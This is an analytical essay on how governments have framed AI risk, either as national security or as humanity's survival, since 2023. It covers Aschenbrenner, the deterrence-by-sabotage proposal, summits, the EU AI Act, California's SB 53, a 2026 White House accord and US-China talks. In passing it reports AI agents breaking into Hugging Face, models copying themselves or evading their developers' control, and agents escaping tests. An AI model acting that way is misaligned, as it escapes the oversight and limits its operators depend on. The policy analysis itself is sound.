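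The treaty was only a partial success, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The sacrifice was also fairly easy for the United States, which hardly needed the weapon it gave up. An agreement to stop terrorists from using AI to design a virus would be similarly easy, because no great power wants them to succeed. An agreement to limit the most capable models would be harder, more like giving up nuclear weapons, because states would be giving up something they value.

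### What American institutions wrote about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both versions of the warning in 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. Most of the scientific statements presented humanity as being in danger. Government texts varied with the institution. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, referred to China 696 times. In that report, 10.67 per cent of the labels concerned militarisation and 3.34 per cent regulation. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60 per cent concerned militarisation and 20.32 per cent regulation.

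A defence commission can be expected to write about defence, and 25 texts cannot represent a whole government. But the commission was already describing AI as part of a contest with China in 2019, four years before the one-sentence statement on extinction. Donald Trump signed an order on "American leadership" in AI that same year. The warnings of 2023 therefore did not create the view of AI as a national security issue. They may have strengthened it by persuading more officials that AI would be decisive, and Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Even without the warnings, chips, money and military uses would have given officials reasons to worry about China.

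### Aschenbrenner's case for a national effort

The best-known argument for treating superintelligence as a national contest is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve very fast. He argued that this would give the leading country a decisive advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. He predicted and supported a vast American government effort, "the Project", and wrote that "the United States must win". He worried most that China or another adversary would steal a system that could automate AI research.

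Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously. He believed researchers could solve the problem if they had enough time, and that going faster now would give the United States a lead over China that let it slow down later. A lead of one or two years would allow an extra six months of work on safety at the critical moment, while a lead of two months would not.

A critic who applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay that year counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". A word count proves little, but the critic also found his argument circular. Aschenbrenner says the contest with China makes a pause impossible, then uses that impossibility to justify entering the contest. He hardly considers whether the American and Chinese governments could agree to stop. If superintelligence costs as much as he predicts, only a few governments and companies could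 afford to build it, which should make a pause easier to organise and verify.

The critic's best point is that an organisation created to win a race may not slow down when it is ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany had surrendered. Later, American officials worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead. China's leaders might also attack before an American superintelligence was finished if they believed it would soon make their nuclear weapons useless.

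None of this shows that a pause would work. Chinese leaders might agree to one and cheat, and if superintelligence is a couple of years away, a treaty might come too late. The negotiations over the Baruch plan took about a year and failed. Aschenbrenner has not shown that the contest is inevitable, as he claims, but his critics have not shown that cooperation is likely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

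In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both the pause and the Project. Dan Hendrycks had organised the 2023 statement in humanity's name. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the national security commission that referred to China 696 times, and Alexandr Wang then ran a company with American defence contracts. They call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". Hendrycks, a leading advocate of the civilisational frame, had therefore adopted the national one too, while still fearing extinction.

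*Superintelligence Strategy* considers a country whose rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, in which case everyone may die, or keep control and dictate terms to everyone else. Either way, the threatened country has a reason to sabotage the project by corrupting the model's training, launching a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bombing the data centre. The rival knows this and does not try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments say in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

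Deterrence is one part of their strategy. They also want countries to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own armies and economies with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues' account of how rivalry affects judgement is useful whatever one thinks of their strategy. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10 per cent if they saw defeat as the alternative. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

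Whether officials choose to race can depend on what they want to protect. To use invented numbers, suppose racing carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that the rival wins. Officials who consider defeat as bad as extinction will race, because 10 is less than 20. Officials who consider it a tenth as bad will hold back, because a 20 per cent chance of defeat is then only as bad as a 2 per cent chance of extinction. If two countries race and each runs an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent.

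The strategy depends on each side recognising a dangerous project in time. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can train a medical model or a military one. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution. They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, partly because nobody could verify it. Yet a country that can watch its rival closely enough to sabotage a project at the right moment can probably also detect a broken treaty. Their real objection is to a treaty with no threat of force behind it, so it doesn't rule out a treaty backed by force.

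### Security in humanity's name

Security policy may be dangerous even when it aims to protect humanity rather than a nation. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) responds to an earlier proposal by Sears that governments should make humanity's survival the aim of security policy. Hobson and Corry worry about "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", because somebody has to decide who belongs to humanity, what threatens it and which measures will save it, and powerful states are best placed to decide. In the past, people who claimed to act for civilisation excluded those they called savages.

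They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm later. An emergency caused by a threat can end, for example when an army withdraws. A risk such as the discovery of a dangerous technology never quite goes away, so a government that treats it as an emergency could keep its special powers permanently. Their example of where this can lead is Bostrom's scenario of cameras on every person. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a focus on risk can have the opposite effect if governments manage risks through ordinary regulation and stop calling them emergencies.

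The atomic case gives the objection some support. Baruch made his proposal in humanity's name, but it would have let the Americans keep their bombs through the early stages. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is also unequal, since it recognises five countries as nuclear powers and requires the rest to do without nuclear weapons, but it has probably made the world safer. Hobson and Corry's short commentary does not explain how to deal with a grave danger without giving somebody the power to act, so it is a better argument for limiting that power than for refusing to grant it.

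Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that companies benefit when AI risk is treated as a matter of national security. They cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make both judgements, and that talk of an arms race and of extinction helps them get unreliable systems into the armed forces under weaker standards than other military equipment must meet. This criticism applies better to talk of an arms race than to talk of extinction, because people who want a halt to superintelligence are asking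 for fewer such systems, and generals who buy them early are usually more worried about China than about extinction.

### Authority and speed

Defenders of a security approach can reply that only security agencies can do the job. Their spies can find out what a foreign laboratory is building, which a civilian regulator cannot do. Because the agencies already handle secrets, they can examine whether a model helps people make biological weapons without publishing the instructions. They also know how to protect a valuable model from foreign thieves, and they can act within hours, as break-ins like those of July 2026 require.

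Much of the case for treating AI as a matter of national security is right, but it supports giving security agencies particular tasks more than general control. A country can ask its intelligence services to guard models against theft and still let a civilian agency decide which models companies may release. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that many proposed rules need no securitisation. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and makers of drugs and aircraft have long accepted similar duties. Securitisation would probably be necessary for a system in which a government or an international body registered and controlled every model above a certain capability.

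Ordinary regulators can also act quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, under existing law and in public view. But by then the two crashes had killed 346 people, and a regulator who waits for such evidence about superintelligence may not get a second chance. Speed therefore depends less on who is in charge than on whether the law lets them act on a warning before anyone is hurt.

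### Observations that would separate the views

Some of these disagreements should become easier to judge as governments act.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry overrides a shared danger | Both powers accept that AI could kill everyone and still speed up | They agree on limits and check them while remaining rivals |
| A national lead buys time for safety | The leading country delays a system for tests once it is well ahead | Its officials find new reasons to hurry as the lead grows |
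| Threats of sabotage prevent a race | A government drops a project, or opens it to inspection, after a rival's warning | Governments hide their data centres, or sabotage starts a wider conflict |
| Security for humanity extends existing power | Inspections bind weaker countries but not the authors of the rules | The strongest countries accept the same inspections, and emergency powers expire |
| Only security agencies can act in time | Civilian regulators learn of dangerous systems too late to stop them | Civilian regulators stop one quickly under published law |

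Sears's claim is the hardest to test because rivalry and national thinking usually rise together. Comparing different subjects within the same negotiation would help, and the dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 may make this possible. If the two governments cooperated against terrorists who use AI but refused any limit on their own best models, military advantage would explain the result at least as well as the way they talk about AI does. If they accepted such a limit after their leaders had come to see loss of control as the greater danger, Sears would have a much stronger case.

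Outsiders may wait a long time for the answer, since security agencies keep their evidence secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but Russia did not admit until 1992 that the Soviets had violated it.

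## Which institutions have taken up AI since 2023

Since 2023, governments have created public bodies, laws and agreements to deal with AI, though security agencies keep much of their work on it secret. Which danger a government told a new body to deal with, what that body can make a company do, and what it has done so far are better evidence of the government's response than speeches about the survival of humanity.

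### Summits with a changing title

In its introduction to the 2023 AI summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, the UK government said the summit would focus on two dangers: misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left other harms to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said it did not mean to play them down.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. It was not binding, but the summit that produced it started a recurring scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chairs.

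In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was more than any government had promised. But the companies set the levels themselves, and the promise gave no government the power to penalise a company that broke it.

The Paris statement of February 2025 was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and British officials complained that it did too little to address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. At the New Delhi summit a year later, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI.

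The summit's title changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact" while AI models became much more capable, so better models are not enough to make governments focus on safety. Scientists kept warning throughout, but the summits still moved away from their original subject. The hosts' industrial aims explain more of the change. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used the Paris summit to announce 109 billion euros of investment in AI in France.

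### Britain's institute and its new name

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023. He quoted the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk in full, but also told people not to lose sleep over the risk. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who said that it is sometimes wise to take science fiction seriously.

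The institute has no power over companies. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes it as neither a regulator nor a policymaker, and says its tests cover misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. It depends on developers for access to their models. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They could have advised against releasing the models but had no power to prevent it.

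Sunak's speech is unusually direct evidence that the extinction warning influenced a government, because he quoted the warning while creating the institute. But the institute grew out of a task force that ministers had announced in April 2023, a month before the Statement appeared. They gave it 100 million pounds, and its purpose was at first partly industrial, to give Britain its own capability in advanced models. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. He was an investor who had just urged companies, in a Financial Times essay, to slow the race to "God-like AI". By the autumn the task force worked mostly on safety.

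The models hardly changed between April and June, while the warnings became much louder. The warnings therefore explain Britain's turn to safety better than new capabilities such as ChatGPT's do, though those capabilities explain why it wanted a task force. Diplomacy also played a part, since Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse of AI, and announced an agreement with Anthropic on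 using AI for economic growth, according to its announcement *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

How much the work changed is disputed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* (2025) reported Kyle saying that it "won't change". But GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025) quotes a government statement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which narrows the earlier interest in effects on society. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence, where it thought the systems' security flaws made them dangerous.

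The extinction warnings don't explain the renaming well. The institute dropped bias from its list but kept fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, so it did not simply replace present harms with distant ones. A new government wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington. Kyle announced the renaming three days after the Paris summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, and presented it as a way to "unleash AI". By June 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates British government. Its stated mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The mission no longer referred to humanity, but the institute's method was much the same.

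### Science and talk at the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and report every year. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss such findings. António Guterres said the two would connect science with policy, let every country take part and reduce fragmentation, as Mishra reported from the Security Council that September.

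Neither body can inspect laboratories or issue orders, and the General Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI. At the same Security Council meeting, Guterres gave governments four priorities. The first, human control over the use of force, falls mostly outside the new bodies' remit. The others were coherent regulation, trustworthy information and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI.

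Bengio co-chairs the panel, according to Reuters, and has told the Security Council that the dangers are "real and imminent". He may raise extreme risks there, but the panel has 39 other members and a broad mandate. Panels like this can influence policy, but slowly. The UN's climate panel has no power over anyone. Its first report, in 1990, still helped governments negotiate a climate treaty within two years, though emissions kept rising for decades afterwards.

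### Catastrophe as a legal term

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft mostly sorted AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules in 2023. Under the final Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

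The preamble to the Act lists risks ranging from bias and disinformation to chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves and problems of control. The drafters attributed the concern with control to "international approaches", which suggests that the warnings and summits of 2023 had influenced them. The release of ChatGPT would probably have forced them to write rules for general models anyway, but it would not by itself have led them to write about models that copy themselves, because no model had done so outside a laboratory.

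In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of the EU AI Act's planned binding rules for general-purpose AI models, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The EU kept the binding rules, which took effect in August 2025. Most leading American developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with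 weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The threshold of fifty people is far below extinction. A court can assess casualties and financial losses after an accident, but nobody could bring a case under a law that applied only to the end of civilisation. The wording still shows which warnings legislators listened to, because it excludes the slow accumulation of harms that Atoosa Kasirzadeh described. Fraud, surveillance and job losses could together do far more than a billion dollars of damage without any single incident meeting the definition.

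Companies had some success in weakening these laws. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed laws in 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors.

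### A review abolished and revived

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models and included measures on privacy, discrimination and lost work, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His action plan that July aimed to keep American leadership in AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The change of government is enough to explain the reversal, since the models were still improving and the warnings had continued.

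On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the logic "structurally identical" to that of the review he had ended 17 months earlier, though this time participation was voluntary. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. According to an adviser cited by PPC Land, Trump put off signing the draft after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

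The obvious new development was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected partners use it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access on the day of the order. OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until July, so that incident cannot have prompted the order. Three years of extinction warnings, including the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, had not persuaded Trump to bring back a review. New capability best explains the order, and pressure from industry best explains its weakness. Earlier warnings may have made officials quicker to see what Mythos meant, but no available record would show this.

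The incidents of July are a better explanation for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of other people's systems;
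- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they don't;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the rest.

The promise to keep models out of other people's systems closely fits what had gone wrong that summer. But the Accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose how strictly to examine itself. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring note a legal risk in the promise to meet regularly and set standards, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies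 for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

On 3 December administration officials met the signatories, who agreed to form the internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls by the end of 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to judge whether the Accord has made any model safer.

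Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it jointly with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the chief technology officer of the Department of War. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, its members agreed to commission a report from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of models. The force has 120 days to finish its own work and must consult consumers and religious organisations as well as companies.

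On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. People who want to prohibit superintelligence use the word as a warning, but the White House chose it to convey AI's "promise" and growing capabilities. The American government now uses the vocabulary of a civilisation-scale issue without most of the alarm. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

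### What a company risks by refusing

A law and a pledge can require nearly the same audit but differ in what happens to a company that does not carry it out.

| Body or agreement | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None, because access is voluntary |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None |
| White House Accord | No penalty in the Accord |
| California's SB 53 | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
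| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |

For a company with a turnover of 20 billion dollars, the maximum European fine is 600 million dollars, and a Californian fine of one million dollars is roughly what the company takes in every half hour. The Commission's power to recall a model matters even more because it could remove a dangerous system from the European market, though it could not stop the developer from training or running the system in California. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026.

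Bodies without enforcement powers have some advantages. A company may show the British institute a weakness that it would hide from a regulator that could fine it. Voluntary promises can also gain some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, including about safety. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would include many of the Accord's principles. But a company can ignore a study or leave an accord if it expects to profit enough from a dangerous model, and those are the companies that most need to be stopped.

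### Three governments' vocabularies

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines whether officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing, who all write about safety and risk, mean the same things by these terms. Guo and Zhang collected laws, executive orders and strategies from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a computer program to record which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 words. They then built a network for each government, linking terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict.

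To measure how closely two terms *x* and *y* belong together, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. The researchers also calculated which terms were linked to other well-connected terms, and took these to be the procedures through which each government exercises power.

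| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to "safety" (NPMI) | health (0.52), security (0.32) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Best-connected terms | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment | generated content, labelling |
| The researchers' reading | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Social infrastructure to keep stable |

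(A notified body is an organisation that checks whether a product meets European rules before it goes on sale, and a conformity assessment is the check.)

The European result is the strongest. The window advances one word at a time, so each appearance of a word falls in 15 windows. "Health" falls in 975, so it must appear at least 65 times. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" falls in only 15 windows, so it almost certainly appears once. Its score is high because it shares 14 of them with "safety", where chance would predict about two. "Reliability" also appears once. In this part of the analysis, the claim that American officials think of safety as engineering performance therefore rests on one use of each word. The finding that American rules are scattered across sectors such as employment and finance does not depend on those two words.

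The problem with the Chinese result is that the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a network of Chinese texts would link the two ideas even if Chinese officials distinguished them carefully. The link to "stability" is better evidence that the texts treat AI as a matter of social order, though that word appears only about nine times. The documents also differ in kind. The AI Act is a law about putting products on the market, and lawyers who write such laws often mention certificates.

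Word networks can show which ideas officials habitually put together, including patterns that a reader of one long law would miss, but not whether an inspector enforces a rule or whether a warning of extinction caused anyone to write it. Guo and Zhang accept that practice may differ from the texts, but still conclude that the three governments regulate fundamentally different things under the same names, and that technical adjustments cannot align their rules. This conclusion goes too far, because whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is the same question in all three places, even if one government calls the answer a product defect and another a threat to stability.

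### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, their first since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The talks resumed two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer's incidents did not prompt them but may have hastened an agreement.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' accounts, which are almost identical, though the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation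 and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told a television interviewer the next day that they had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. This sounds broader than a statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it comes from one official's account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency reported Xi's words as a more general call to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither version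 specifies what counts as a major action or how anyone would check compliance, and involving humans could mean only that an officer has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets.

The summit produced no limit on either country's models. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips, including their use by Chinese companies in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI almost entirely positive and repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

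So far, as with the treaty on biological weapons, neither side has given up much of an advantage by cooperating. A warning about a runaway AI agent helps the country that receives it and may stop its government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

The channel will also test Guo and Zhang's conclusion. Two governments can exchange warnings without sharing a theory of safety, but they must agree on what to report. If American officials reported agents that escaped from a test, while Chinese officials reported only AI that threatened public order, both governments could keep their promises and still not receive the warnings they needed.

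## Whether long-run risk crowds out present harms

California's SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state if one of its advanced models escapes control and injures somebody, but not if a hiring program wrongly turns away thousands of women. If legislators had never heard warnings of extinction, they might have written a law about hiring programs instead, or no law at all.

Applied to institutions, the distraction hypothesis holds that warnings about long-run risk have drawn time, money and legal protection away from people whom AI already harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent distraction among people who read headlines, but the hypothesis could still be true of institutions. A reader can worry about both fraud and extinction, while legislatures have limited sitting days and foundations have limited budgets.

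The crowding-out argument needs three premises: institutions have limited attention, existential risk takes some of it, and present harms would otherwise have received it. Few people would deny the first. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by AI researchers in Noema, adds that people take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Existential risk has clearly taken some of the attention. At Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to it, and the other dealt with democracy, rights and fairness.

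It is much harder to establish whether present harms would otherwise have had that share. The Noema essayists feared that talk of extinction by AI would distract people from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war, rather than from AI's present harms.

### The critics' case

Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both arguments are more about power than attention, and they would hold even if newspapers had room to cover both present harms and long-run risks.

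Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) also quotes the editors' demand that the then-upcoming British summit include researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities at risk. The same post complains that the editors dismissed AGI risk without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023) wrote a reply to the editors, *Nature and the Machines*.

Alex Hanna, of DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in 2024. They list present harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They accuse corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific" research reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Their main political example is the promises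 that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless and aimed at theoretical threats. The first criticism is stronger than the second, because the promises were voluntary but included research on bias, discrimination and privacy.

Hanna and Bender are sure that the larger danger is imaginary, partly because they think language models cannot reason. They compare the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random. This argument looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the break-in does not make a wrongful arrest less urgent, and a reader who rejects Hanna and Bender's view of the technology can still accept their list of present harms.

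AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decisions, makes a more careful argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously and accept that accountability work now and safety research later could in theory inform each other. They think this fails in practice because some philosophers and funders treat extinction as categorically more important than any present injury, so concern about extinction is bound to override concern about present harms.

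They cite as evidence the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) directed to AI safety research. They also mention a fellowship through which it placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of the four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI.

This shows that concern about long-run risk had influence, but not that it displaced work on present harms. Open Philanthropy has spent even more on global health, including malaria, so its staff did not let extinction override everything else. If they had never worried about AI, the $336 million might well have gone to preventing pandemics, and much of it seems unlikely to have reached people who study biased algorithms. Only one of the nine Insight Forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.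 That range of topics is not what one would expect if long-run risk had captured the agenda, although an adviser can influence a senator in ways that no list of topics reveals.

### Attention, money and law since 2023

People who say that long-run risk crowds out present harms and people who deny it can both be right about the same figures. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds two hearings on AI one year, both about present harms. The next year, after warnings of extinction, it holds ten, six of them about present harms. A critic can say that the share of hearings about present harms has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, and a defender can say that the number has tripled.

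Neither answer shows whether the warnings crowded out present harms, because ChatGPT would have led to more hearings even without them. Suppose the number of hearings on present harms rose to six. If it would have risen to eight without the warnings, they prevented two hearings, but if it would have risen to only four, they added two. Nobody can observe how many there would have been, so evidence that attention to present harms did not fall rules out only the worst version of the hypothesis, in which attention falls outright.

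In late 2023, an AI governance researcher whose own work was closer to existential risk than to present harms collected evidence of this kind, including a statistical model of Google searches since January 2022. The model controlled for general interest in AI, which raises searches for everything connected with it, and estimated the additional effect of interest in existential risk. The researcher tested 14 subjects, advocates and organisations associated with present harms, and found no clear effect on ten of them. Interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in existential risk, while interest in "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell. The effects were modest, at most about 0.4 standard deviations.

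The researcher called this weak evidence, since other causes could have affected the searches. Another problem is that Bender was in the news partly for attacking the extinction warnings, so some of the people who looked her up may have been reading about extinction rather than bias.

Grants are a better measure, because money a foundation gives to one cause is not available for another. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. In October 2025 a group of ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities, through a programme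 called Humanity AI. Foundations change their priorities slowly, so the 2023 grants alone would prove little, but a shift of money away from these subjects should have been visible by 2025.

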